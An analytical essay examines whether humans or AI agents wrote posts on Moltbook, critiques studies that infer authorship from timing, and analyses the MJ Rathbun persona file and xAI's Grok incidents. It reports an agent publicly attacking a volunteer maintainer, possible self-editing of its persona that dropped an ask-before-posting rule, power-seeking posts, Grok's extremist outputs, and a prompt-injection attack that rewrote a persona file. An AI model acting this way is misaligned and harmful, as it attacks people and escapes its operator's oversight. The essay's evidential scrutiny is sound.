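These two accounts distort any count of what agents say. 10a Labs classified 41,793 of its 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. If its classifier caught all of the spam, about a sixth of those harmful posts came from the two accounts on one day. Anyone searching the same data for hostility to humans would find "No more humans" more than 5,000 times, and could mistake one person's slogan for a widespread attitude among agents.

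### Two thirds human, by one estimate

Propensity Labs, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous tendencies, reported in *Moltbook as a setting to analyze power seeking behaviour*, posted on the forum LessWrong, that power-seeking agents had disproportionate influence on Moltbook. After it emerged that many of the site's agents might be people, the group tried to measure authorship directly in a follow-up, *Humans on Moltbook*.

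The group gave each of the 1,000 most popular posts an authorship score. A language model's assessment of writing style, structure, "emotional authenticity" and the specificity of claims made up 70% of the score. Simple statistics, such as vocabulary variety, variation in sentence length and punctuation density, made up the other 30%. By this score, humans probably wrote about two thirds of the posts and 54 of the 93 that the group had flagged as power-seeking, such as calls for a coalition of agents. Yet the group found that AI agents were 1.43 times as likely as humans to produce power-seeking posts.

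Both results can be true because one compares totals and the other compares rates. Rounding the human share to exactly two thirds gives these figures:

| Judged author | Popular posts | Flagged as power-seeking | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 667 | 54 | 8.1% |
| AI | about 333 | 39 | 11.7% |

Humans wrote more of the flagged posts because they wrote twice as many posts overall. Dividing 11.7 by 8.1 gives roughly the published ratio.

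Labeling errors or chance could explain the ratio. If the method had mislabeled just nine human posts among the 39 as AI posts, correcting the labels would make the two rates equal. Even with perfect labels, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen.

The labels are far from perfect. Propensity Labs reports no test of its method on posts with known authors. It concedes that people could have pasted in text from a chatbot, which the method would label as AI. The method could just as easily label an agent's post as human, because an agent with a chatty persona may write loose, uneven sentences.

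The group also reasons circularly about individual posts, treating talk about being an AI as a sign that an AI wrote them. For example, it counts a coded message about "the swarm" as probably AI-written, partly because the theme suits an AI collective and the account is named "swarms". But a person pretending to be a sinister AI would choose the same theme and name. If the language model that scored the posts used the same cues, it would tend to label posts about AI power as AI-written because of their subject, and that alone could produce the 1.43.

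The group's claim that AI disproportionately engages with power-seeking content compares AI authors with human ones, so it depends on labeling the authors correctly. The group's answer that authorship matters less than this pattern therefore doesn't work.

The two-thirds figure has the same problems, although it would take many more errors to overturn it. GPTZero, a company that sells a detector for AI-written text, analysed 134 posts from the site and suggested that AI may dominate the platform while humans using ChatGPT write many of the posts that attract attention. The sample is tiny, and a text detector can't tell an agent's post from one that a person had ChatGPT write. Humans seem to have been involved in a large share of the popular posts, but the evidence is too weak to give a figure.

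### Scott Alexander's case for real agents

Alexander was writing for people who thought the whole site was made up. To test this, he asked his own agent to take part, and its comments were much like everyone else's. He also thought there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for humans to have typed them all.

The number of comments supports his argument. Engadget counted 1.4 million in the site's first days, or more than 80 for each of the 17,000 owners. A script could post that many, but it couldn't write varied, relevant replies by pasting fixed text, so a language model must have written most of them. The argument is weaker for posts, which most of the famous screenshots showed. Alexander counted 100,000 posts after four days, or about six per owner, and people could have written that many by hand.

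News reports sometimes overstated his claim. DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) reports him as saying that none of the posts can be text dictated word for word by a human, but he wrote only that not all of them can be. He expected a "wide variety" of prompting, including some dictated text, and warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

Some critics overstated how much humans control the agents. The MIT Technology Review article quoted at length in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) described even the posts that bots wrote as "more puppetry than autonomy". In it, Cobus Greyling of the agent company Kore.ai claims that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Humans set up the accounts and write the first instructions, but an agent on a heartbeat may comment on posts its operator has never seen. Greyling is therefore wrong if he means that a human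 directs each post.

After the first weekend, Alexander searched X for people describing the prompts they had given their agents. He found three examples and added a fourth from an agent that had posted about its own prompt. Most amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". Four volunteered examples are weak evidence, as he says himself, and readers can't recover the other prompts from the posts. Still, if such prompts were common, they would explain much of the agents' strange behavior. An agent told to be provocative is following instructions when it writes a manifesto against humans, even though its operator never asked for that manifesto.

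Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". He noticed that agents kept founding religions, movements and projects but rarely continued them, and he suspected that humans had helped with the exceptions. The person whose agent founded Crustafarianism said that it had happened "while I slept". Alexander at first treated this claim as good evidence if true, but by the second post he doubted it, though he admitted that he had no conclusive evidence.

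His reason was that the best models of the time could complete, without guidance, only tasks that take a person up to about four hours, and keeping a religion going for three days seemed beyond that. This is a weak argument that a human was involved, because the four-hour figure comes from programming tasks, and an agent with a heartbeat and notes about its religion in its memory files doesn't need to plan three days ahead. Alexander allows for something like this when he mentions standing prompts that tell an agent to keep working on the same religion. He also expected the four-hour limit to double every five months, so persistence is even weaker evidence of a human behind an agent running in late 2026.

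### Moltbook after the first weeks

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to the Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, praising Moltbook as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

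*Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, drew on 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments collected on 1 October. At the time, Moltbook claimed 2.92 million registered agents but listed only 214,000 (7.3%) as verified and linked to a human. Owners claim an agent by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. This gives an investigator someone to ask, but it doesn't show whether the owner or the agent wrote a given post.

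References to the religion Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% of Exame's sampled posts in the viral phase to 0.7% between June and September, and terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1%. Posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%, and posts about security and permissions roughly doubled.

Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in the June-to-September sample, compared with 6% for the ten busiest in the viral phase. Half of the decline in posts about the agents' own existence could therefore reflect what ten operators told their agents to write about, rather than agents losing interest once people stopped watching.

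## What posting times and public text can show

Even when an agent clearly wrote a post, a person may have told it to, and outsiders usually have only the posting times and the text as evidence. Two papers disagree about how much this evidence can show. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) of Tsinghua University claims to separate human-influenced accounts on Moltbook from autonomous ones by the rhythm of their posts. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can tell from public information whether a human directed a particular post, and that better tools won't change this.

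Irregular posting is poor evidence of human involvement. Outsiders can never completely rule out a hidden instruction, but that does not prove that attribution is impossible.

### How Li measures regularity

According to Li, Moltbook's instructions had agents check the site every four hours or more (the "heartbeat"), so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should make the intervals uneven.

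He measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Dividing by the mean lets him compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

If the gaps are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, their mean is 4 hours. The gaps differ from the mean by 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing 2 by the number of gaps, five, gives 0.4, whose square root, about 0.63 hours, is the standard deviation. The score is 0.63 divided by 4, or about 0.16. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 20 and 3 hours have a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of about 7.6 hours, so their score is about 1.5.

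Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, a score above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as ambiguous. In the latest version of his paper, dated 12 February, he excluded comments and required at least five posts per account, which left 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in his data. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1.0, and 29.9% fell in between.

### What the 54% figure means

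People soon began citing the 54.8% as a measure of how much of Moltbook was human. Shambaugh cited it as the share of the site's activity that came from humans posing as bots. Roy (2026), in *Why the “AI Agents Interacting” Story Around Moltbook Is Misleading*, writes that academic research links most agent behaviour to human coordination.

Li's figure is a share of accounts, so it doesn't directly measure the share of posts or comments. It also leaves out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. The 5,387 irregular accounts make up 9.6% of all the accounts in his data, and the regular ones make up 2.7%. Li infers only that humans influenced the irregular accounts, which could mean that an operator occasionally told a real agent to post. Shambaugh used the figure to support the possibility of a human impostor in the matplotlib case, so these limits weaken the evidence for that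 explanation.

Li revised the paper quickly, so other figures are also in circulation. Euronews (2026) reported that 27% of accounts followed the heartbeat pattern and 37% posted in a less regular, human-like way. Those figures match the first version, dated 7 February, which covered 7,807 accounts over ten days.

Li attributes the drop in regular accounts, from 26.5% to 15.3%, to the longer observation period and to leaving out comments. He doesn't mention that he also raised the minimum from three posts to five. Three posts have only two gaps between them, and two gaps are often similar by chance. An account posting three times at completely random moments would score below 0.5 about half the time, or about a third of the time with a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. Some of the "autonomous" accounts in the first version may have looked regular only by chance.

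### Irregular agents and punctual humans

Li did not know any account's instructions, so he could not check his labels. Scoring a few hypothetical accounts gives some idea of how accurate the labels would be.

| Imaginary account | Score | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wakes every 4 hours and always posts | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent wakes every 4 hours and posts half the time | about 0.7 | Ambiguous |
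| An agent wakes every 4 hours and writes three posts, a few minutes apart | about 1.4 | Human-influenced |
| An agent posts every 4 hours, 21 times, then again after a 44-hour outage | about 1.4 | Human-influenced |
| A person writes a week's posts and a timer uploads one every 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous |

In the first four rows, nobody asked for any particular post, while in the last row a person dictated everything. Li's reading is right only for the first row.

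The second row follows from a formula. If an agent posts at random at a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its score is the square root of 1 − *p*, so it must post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. Li describes the agents as deciding at each wake-up whether to post or comment, so many agents that run entirely on a timer should end up in his ambiguous group.

Agents also wake at other times. *Autoreflection* criticises Li's inference on this point and lists some ordinary causes: another account mentions the agent, a request fails and the program retries it, the operator closes the laptop, or the operator runs out of paid model use. An agent woken by other people's activity posts when those people are active. If those wake-ups were random and independent, the agent's score would be about 1, which is Li's boundary for human influence. Li leaves out comments, which reduces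 this problem because most reactions on Moltbook are comments.

Punctual posting has a similar weakness. Li concedes that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals. A punctual agent may also be writing about topics that its operator set in a configuration file. *Autoreflection* allows that regularity can settle the matter, and it does settle whether a program is doing the posting, since hardly anyone posts exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. It doesn't follow that the program, or the model it runs, chose the content.

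In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure and drew the opposite conclusion. They scored the 100 most active accounts still running in early March and found 99 of them irregular. Half of the busiest account's 58,995 actions came within 0.012 seconds of the one before. They took the irregularity as a sign of software that works in bursts and then goes idle. Their result doesn't contradict Li's numbers, because they counted comments and set their threshold at 0.7, but it does show that very irregular accounts can be fully automated.

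Li would have missed much of this evidence because he discards gaps of less than a second as duplicate submissions. Those gaps are the clearest sign of automated posting. One of his "human-influenced" clusters consists of 118 copies of the "Karma for Karma" spam. A human was probably behind the spam, but the timing is evidence only of the script that posted it.

Patterns across the whole site are also hard to interpret. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found almost no four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's comments, with a strength of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is only weak evidence against Li, because agents that woke every four hours but started at different times would produce no rhythm in the total. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found activity peaked during North American and European business hours and took this as a sign that humans were triggering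 posts. But agents running on people's laptops would also be most active then, because that is when the laptops are open.

### What changed between Li's two versions

If irregular timing indicates human influence, other signs of human influence should be more common among irregular accounts, as they were in the first version of Li's paper. The share of agents whose owner had an X account with no followers rose from 18.3% in the most regular group to 28.5% in the most irregular, and a content score based on things like promotional language doubled. Li said this agreement validated the timing measure.

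The agreement disappeared five days later. The latest version reports no significant association between timing and either content or ownership. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is 0.04 in both cases. Li now says that timing and content capture different dimensions of human involvement. That may be true, but then he should not have counted the earlier agreement as strong support. However, the newer content markers were crude, relying on matching phrases such as "done" and "completed". If they detected nothing, they would show no association with timing even if the timing measure was sound.

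Li discloses in his author's note that he went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools, and may have left errors.

### Who started the viral themes

The claim that got the most attention was that humans were behind Moltbook's famous content. Li searched for the first post on each of six themes and looked up the timing score of the account that wrote it. He writes in the abstract that four of the six traced to irregular accounts, but the results section lists only three: claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism, and cryptocurrency promotion. The fourth theme, hostility towards humans, began with an account that scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range.

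Li counts it as human-driven because such posts fell sevenfold after a shutdown of the site, from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%. He reasons that content that needed human effort would fade when operators had to reconnect their agents. But posts in which agents talked about "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than any of the three themes from irregular accounts, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption of Moltbook's own topic suggestions. So he accepts that a theme can fade steeply without humans withdrawing their effort. A topic that was in the news for a few days might also fade anyway.

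A timing score reveals little about a single account, as the consciousness theme shows. Li's earliest example of the theme is a post from 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which he considers too sophisticated for an "untrained system" and consistent with careful human writing. Any good language model could write such a post. It is very probably "Error Correction is Everywhere" by an agent called Dominus, which *Autoreflection* also discusses. The same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software was clearly posting from the account, whatever its timing score.

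*Autoreflection* makes the opposite mistake when it says that this kind of timing can "rule out human puppeteering". Posts can appear too fast for a human to have typed them and still follow an operator's instructions. The paper's main example is eudaemon_0, the campaigner for encrypted messaging, which once published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody typed those into Moltbook by hand, but the agent's operator had built a messaging app and could have told it to bring up private messaging in every thread.

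### The shutdown as a test

Neither content nor ownership supports Li's measure, so he relies mainly on the shutdown. He reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after its security breach and reset every agent's access key, so operators had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that his measure therefore identified the right accounts.

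A quick return shows that the operator is attentive. That person might dictate the agent's posts, or might be a hobbyist who checks every hour that the agent is running and never tells it what to write.

The comparison is also out of date. It uses the first version's figure of 36.9% for the overall share of irregular accounts, but that share is 54.8% in the latest version. The test statistic is the same in both versions to two decimal places, so Li seems to have copied the whole comparison without redoing it. If the 87.7% still held under the new rules, the difference would shrink from about 51 percentage points to 33.

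Even that difference may have arisen simply because the early returners had been away. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record, and the table above shows that one such gap can make a regular agent look irregular. Li's methods section doesn't mention correcting for this.

When Li scored accounts only on their posts from 3 to 6 February, the method classified 47.9% as autonomous. He explains this by saying that heartbeat agents needed no reconfiguring and resumed before human operators did. That contradicts his claim that human-operated agents returned first, yet he presents both results as support for the method. The 47.9% result is what one would expect if the shutdown gap had been inflating the scores, since a window that begins at the restart excludes the gap.

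It isn't clear that the site was offline when Li says it was. He dates the shutdown from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere he gives the start as 1 February, which would make it 44 hours. But his own data include comments from 2 February, and *Autoreflection* quotes posts from 1 and 2 February. Eziz found a gap of almost 42 hours in the comments, but it ended at 04:20 on 2 February, and the archive still recorded 38,166 posts during it. In Eziz's data, comments then continued without a break for 63.5 hours, and more than half of that time falls within Li's shutdown. There may have been a partial outage, or many agents may have lost access at different times. Neither would give Li the clean before-and-after comparison he needs.

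### Why no single post can prove its origin

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues give each post a hidden label, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. An outsider can see the post's text, time, community, votes and replies, but not the operator's private instructions. The researchers conjecture that these public observations can never identify the label of an individual post.

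Their argument starts with any post that an agent wrote without being asked. An operator could have privately told an agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, and the result could have been the same post. Everything the public can see fits both histories, so outsiders can't tell which one happened. Real instructions range from vague guidance to dictation, but if outsiders can't tell even the two extremes apart, they can't place a post somewhere in the middle either.

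Posting times can suggest that an agent acted autonomously only when it responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have noticed the event, typed an instruction and sent it. A slower response could be either autonomous or instructed.

They think the exception covers little of Moltbook's activity, but it may cover a good share of the comments. Eziz found that only about one comment in ten received a direct reply, but half of those replies arrived within 4.6 seconds, too fast for an operator to have read the comment and typed a request, and 88% arrived within 30 seconds. But the exception applies only when a reply is recognizably a response to the specific event, and many comments on Moltbook were too generic for that.

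An operator who expects a maintainer to reject their agent's code could also tell the agent beforehand to attack him by name if he does. The attack might then appear within seconds of the rejection even though the operator directed it. A fast response therefore rules out only instructions sent after the rejection. In the matplotlib case, timing doesn't rule out even those, because the agent spent long enough on research and writing for an operator to have sent a short message.

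### What groups of accounts reveal

Zerhoudi and colleagues think outsiders can still learn something from large groups of accounts. They ranked about 47,000 accounts by five signals: reputation on the site, a verified email address, a link to an owner's outside account, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the ratio of comments to posts. They compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%.

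In the lower group, 52% of accounts were "one-shot" accounts, compared with 18% in the upper group. The lower group also took part in fewer communities and wrote in a more uniform style. These are differences between better- and worse-established accounts. None of the five signals shows whether an operator directed the posts, so the comparison can't show what share of posts humans directed. The researchers accept that this share is unknown.

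Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the better-established accounts posted less evenly, which they describe as more spontaneous. Li would instead take this unevenness as a sign of human prompting. Neither interpretation has much support without accounts whose instructions are known.

An automated pattern search found private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity, in the text of 26.8% of posts. The researchers treat such leaks as possible signs of human direction, but say that their absence proves nothing. The leaks are themselves weak evidence, since an agent can mention its operator's name in a post that the operator knows nothing about.

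A post that discloses the operator's instruction is more useful. In a post quoted in *Autoreflection*, an agent called S1nth says that its human told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled through his phone. If that is true, the operator told S1nth to post but left the content to the model. But this claim is only as reliable as anything else an agent writes about itself, and a model might well invent such a detail because it is funny.

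### Possible does not mean equally likely

The argument by construction shows that a hidden instruction could have produced any post, but not that this is equally likely for every post. Someone judging a case usually needs to know which explanation is more probable, and public evidence can change the probabilities without proving either explanation.

Suppose an agent praises an encrypted messaging app that its owner sells, and before reading the post, an investigator thought it equally likely that the owner had or had not asked for it. If such praise is ten times as common in directed posts as in undirected ones, the odds become ten to one, or about 91%, that the owner asked. But an agent that helps its owner build the app might mention it without being asked. If such praise is then only twice as common in directed posts, the probability drops to 67%. Vague reflections on whether machines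 can feel may be about equally common in directed and undirected posts, in which case the investigator would learn almost nothing from the text about whether the owner asked for it.

Nobody has measured these rates. Li recommends experiments with agents whose prompts the researchers know. The thirteen Moltbook agents run by Wilson and colleagues would be a good place to start, because their instructions are known. Researchers could add a second group of agents ordered to write particular posts and measure how often timing and text reveal those orders.

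The conjecture is strongest when the operator wants to hide. An operator who knows which signs investigators look for can tell the agent to avoid them, and the public traces of a directed post would then look much like those of an undirected one. Most operators have no reason to do this, but one whose agent has just smeared somebody has a reason to hide their part. They would need to have planned for that before the post went up, since they can't change the timestamps afterwards.

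The conjecture also assumes that the agent's configuration stays private. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing the prompts behind their agents, and an operator can do the same by publishing the persona file.

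## Reading persona files and prompts after they are published

In two well-known cases, the operators published instructions that outsiders don't normally see. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, released the agent's SOUL.md file. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put prompts on GitHub for Grok, a chatbot that replies to people who mention its account on the social network X.

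Before asking what a line in a persona file or prompt did, an investigator needs to know whether anyone chose it. Both sets of instructions are in plain English, which makes it easy to pick out the most aggressive line and blame that. One commenter on Hacker News called Rathbun's file malicious because it begins "You're not a chatbot", which they took as an order to impersonate a human. But every new OpenClaw agent starts with that sentence, including agents that never insult anyone.

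### Comparing MJ Rathbun's file with the default

Shambaugh reprinted Rathbun's whole file in his fourth post and linked to a comparison with OpenClaw's default. The comparison only works with the default from the right month. The file's line "An assistant with no personality is a search engine with extra steps" appears almost word for word in OpenClaw's February template, but it looks original beside the current one, which has a shorter sentence in its place. *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (skills421, 2026), a post on a personal blog, preserves the February version. RustyClaw, a program that models its default persona on OpenClaw's, has the same wording and adds a section on learning.

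Rathbun's file also shares many sentences with the "Molty prompt" in OpenClaw's personality guide. An operator can paste this ready-made prompt into the chat to have a bland agent rewrite its own SOUL.md.

| In Rathbun's file | Closest known source |
|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot." | Default |
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | None; the default has "You're becoming someone." |
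| "Just answer", with a ban on opening with "Great question" | Molty prompt, plus a swear word |
| "Have strong opinions" | Molty prompt, joined to a sentence from the default |
| "Don't stand down" | None |
| "Be resourceful" | Default, reworded, plus a swear word |
| Lines on brevity, humour, swearing and calling things out | Molty prompt, much of it word for word |
| "Champion Free Speech" | None |
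| "Don't be an asshole" and "Everything else is fair game" | None; they stand where the default lists boundaries |
| "Be a coding agent you'd actually want to use" | Default, adapted |
| Lines on memory, reporting changes and "yours to evolve" | Default, word for word |

It isn't certain that the Molty prompt existed in February. The earliest dated copy is in OpenClaw release 2026.5.7, presumably from May, but the guide mentions correcting a file name that had turned into a web link. This suggests that someone copied the prompt from a chat or social network where it was already circulating. The prompt's sentences have since spread, and a research agent described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has several of them in its own persona file. Rathbun's lines probably came from the prompt or from an older text that both drew on.

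A change of pronouns suggests that a model did the rewriting. The Molty prompt says "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so," where "I" is the operator. Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." Here "I" is the agent, although almost everywhere else in the file the agent is "you". A model turning the operator's request into a promise would naturally make this switch, while a person copying sentences into a file would have less reason to.

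If that is what happened, the evidence for gradual drift is weaker than Shambaugh thought. He took the AI-sounding lines as a sign that the agent had edited its persona over time. But they could all have come from one rewrite that the operator requested, with OpenClaw supplying most of the wording.

The rewrite may also have removed a safeguard on public actions. The February default included the line "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" and another line instructing agents to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Rathbun's file has neither. The Molty prompt includes an instruction to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook, and a rule about checking before making public statements could easily appear in one. An operator who only wanted a livelier agent might have lost this safeguard without noticing.

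That is a guess, since nobody has shown that the operator used the prompt. Rathbun's file also lacks the sentence about talking to the assistant at 2 a.m. that the prompt calls for. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md, a separate file, included a rule that agents should ask before posting in public. Shambaugh reprints only the persona file, so we can't tell from his post whether this agent still had that rule.

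### Spelling mistakes and apostrophes

Three lines without a known source are the ones people quote most: the "God" line, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Two contain mistakes, "Your a" for "You're a" and "1st ammendment". Language models seldom misspell common words unless they are copying, so a human probably typed both. The operator's own statement has similar mistakes, such as "rather then" and "engagment". Many people make such mistakes, so the resemblance is only slight evidence that the operator typed the lines.

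The spelling mistake in the free-speech line matters most, because the operator says they don't know where that line came from and suspects the agent picked it up on Moltbook. The agent could have copied the misspelling from a post or from a message its operator had sent. A simpler explanation is that the operator wrote the line and forgot, or would rather not say.

"Don't stand down" has no spelling mistakes, but in Shambaugh's reprint it is the only line of the file with curly apostrophes. He had taken the curly apostrophes in the operator's statement as a sign that the operator wrote it in a word processor. By the same reasoning, someone may have typed this line in another program and pasted it in. But some language models also produce curly apostrophes, and this operator switched between several models, so one of them may have added the line. In either case, it probably entered the file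 separately from the lines around it.

This clue is easily lost, because copying text from one program to another can change its apostrophes. The Decoder's reprint has straight apostrophes throughout, so anyone working from that copy would miss the difference.

### Whether the file explains the attack

Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent whose persona calls it a programming god would write a rant against someone who had rejected its code. He points to the lines about strong opinions, resourcefulness, calling things out and free speech. His list omits the most relevant line, "Don't stand down", which continues with "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Push back when necessary". This gives the agent a way to interpret opposition as well as respond to it. A maintainer who closes a request under a project rule isn't bullying anyone, but an agent with this line in its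 prompt is more likely to see the closure as bullying.

A commenter on Hacker News defended the agent, arguing that calling out hypocrisy and discrimination is a normal human value that AI companies reinforce in training. The commenter said the persona file then led the agent to misread a routine rejection as discrimination. On this view, the agent had ordinary values but got the facts wrong, and the remedy is a model that makes fewer serious mistakes.

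Other people were struck by how mild the file is. Shambaugh noticed that it contains no jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration" with no line about being evil. If so, it seems the malice must have come from the model.

That conclusion is premature, because "tame" describes how the file strikes a human reader, and its effect on a model could be different. Theahura also suspected that the file's lines about being a god and championing free speech "may have set it off".

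The file also contains a rule against what the agent did. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule" is "Don't be an asshole", and the line on calling things out includes "Charm over cruelty". Most people would say that a public post calling a volunteer insecure breaks both. The agent therefore had conflicting instructions, and the model resolved the conflict in favour of fighting back. This is some evidence against blaming the persona alone.

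The persona file's rule against being an asshole isn't strong evidence, because it is so vague. An agent that believes it is exposing prejudice won't think of itself as the asshole, and the file makes everything else "fair game". The default file's rule about asking first, which this file lacks, would have worked better, since an agent can follow it without judging its own manners.

The stock lines alone are unlikely to explain the attack. OpenClaw offers the Molty prompt to users who find their agent dull, so many agents presumably have the same sentences about strong opinions and swearing, yet there has been no known wave of attacks on volunteers. Something else probably contributed, such as the new lines, the particular model, or the situation. Few agents probably had both a blog and a rejected pull request, so the situation may explain a lot.

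SOUL.md doesn't mention a blog. The operator said the instructions to blog often and to respond without asking came separately. Someone who had only SOUL.md could explain the agent's tone but not why it published an article instead of leaving a rude comment. The Decoder wrote in a subheading that the personality file "drove the agent's aggression". The file probably made a combative response more likely, but nobody has shown by how much.

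### Who wrote a file that the agent can edit

When asked about the two combative lines, the operator wrote that they could not tell "which specific model iteration introduced or modified some of these lines". This answer presupposes that a model made the changes. The operator described Moltbook's influence only as an assumption ("I assume").

Another commenter on Hacker News thought this sounded like an excuse made up afterwards, and found it odd that someone running a "social experiment" had not kept track of the configuration. Not knowing is convenient when it concerns the two lines that look worst, but it is also what one would expect from an operator who, by their own account, sent five-to-ten-word replies and let the agent manage itself. Shambaugh wrote in a Hacker News thread that he had asked the operator which parts the file started with, and a full answer would be more useful than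 any analysis of the file's style.

The file instructs the agent to tell the user about any change. If the agent added the combative lines itself, it either disobeyed this instruction or reported the change to an operator who ignored it. The agent also published its own copy of the file in a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", but that copy lacks the last several lines, where the permission to edit the file appears. The agent may have cut its copy short, but the difference between the two versions leaves some doubt about what was in its prompt.

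Asking the agent who wrote its persona file doesn't help. In the same post, it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." An agent starts each session with only the information in its files and prompt, so unless it has kept notes on its edits, it can't identify them any better than another reader could. skills421 describes a similar passage in the private soul file of OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. His agent helped write the file and included a note that it would not remember doing so.

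Agents do add rules to their own descriptions when allowed to. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation of 25 agents on a grid where access to water affects survival, each agent could revise its identity profile. In the pilot data, 27 of the 111 boundaries that agents added were about self-deception. Self-editing is therefore a realistic explanation for new lines in a persona file, but the pilot findings are only descriptive, and resolving not to deceive oneself is very different from "Don't stand down". The simulation also kept each agent's original profile and saved the current one at fixed intervals, and similar records would have allowed Rathbun's operator to date every line.

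As a simpler precaution, Wilson and colleagues gave none of their thirteen Moltbook agents permission to change its SOUL.md. They say they wanted to prevent the personality drift "documented" by Shambaugh. He had only listed drift as one possibility and suspected that some had occurred, so "documented" overstates the evidence. Locking the file was still a good idea, because it leaves no doubt about who wrote the persona.

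A stranger might also have used prompt injection to add a line to the persona file, a possibility that *Autoreflection* raises. ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, an unofficial manual, describes how security researchers at Zenity Labs demonstrated such an attack. They hid instructions in a document that an agent processed, took control of the agent, and changed its persona file. A scheduled task then restored the malicious text every two minutes. Nothing suggests that anyone did this to MJ Rathbun.

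What the file can explain depends on who wrote it. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the line was an outside influence on the model. If the model added it unasked, the line came from the model's own behaviour, and blaming the file for the attack leaves open why the model wrote the line a few days earlier. Because this operator regularly switched models, one company's model may also have written the line and another company's model acted on it.

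### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

As both the developer and operator of Grok, xAI trains the model and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request and serve much the same purpose as a persona file. It can therefore investigate an incident far better than any outsider. But xAI also sells the model, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that blame someone's change to the prompt rather than the model.

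In May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Neowin, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process but did not name the person responsible. The company announced stricter controls and began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Its page there lists a repository with the prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot on X.

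If the explanation is true, a human asked for the political message and the model followed the instruction. However, xAI described the change without quoting it. The instruction may have been to raise the subject everywhere, or it may have covered only questions about South Africa, in which case the model applied it to unrelated conversations. That would be a weakness in the model, and it could make the model misapply a harmless instruction too. The exact wording would have helped to show which of these happened.

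### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. PolitiFact lists this among the chatbot's worst incidents of the year. xAI first responded the same day through Grok's own account, saying that it was deleting posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the message, in which xAI also credited X's users with helping it to "quickly identify and update the model".

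A few days after treating the model as the thing to fix, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model", according to an article carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the update had accidentally restored retired instructions, which were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

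xAI said it had found the "operative lines" through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system and runs it again to see what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI blamed, which told Grok to:

- speak bluntly, even if that offended "people who are politically correct"
- work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in the reply
- answer as a person would and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post already contained

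None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The second fits xAI's account best, because a bot that reflects the tone of whatever it is answering will answer an extremist in an extremist's tone. But someone reading the prompt to find the cause would have stopped at the first line and probably skipped the other two, which could come from any company's social media guide. Testing can identify a bland line like the second, whereas a person who judges lines by how nasty they sound will usually miss it. The same could be true of Rathbun's file, where nobody knows what "Be resourceful" contributed to the research on Shambaugh.

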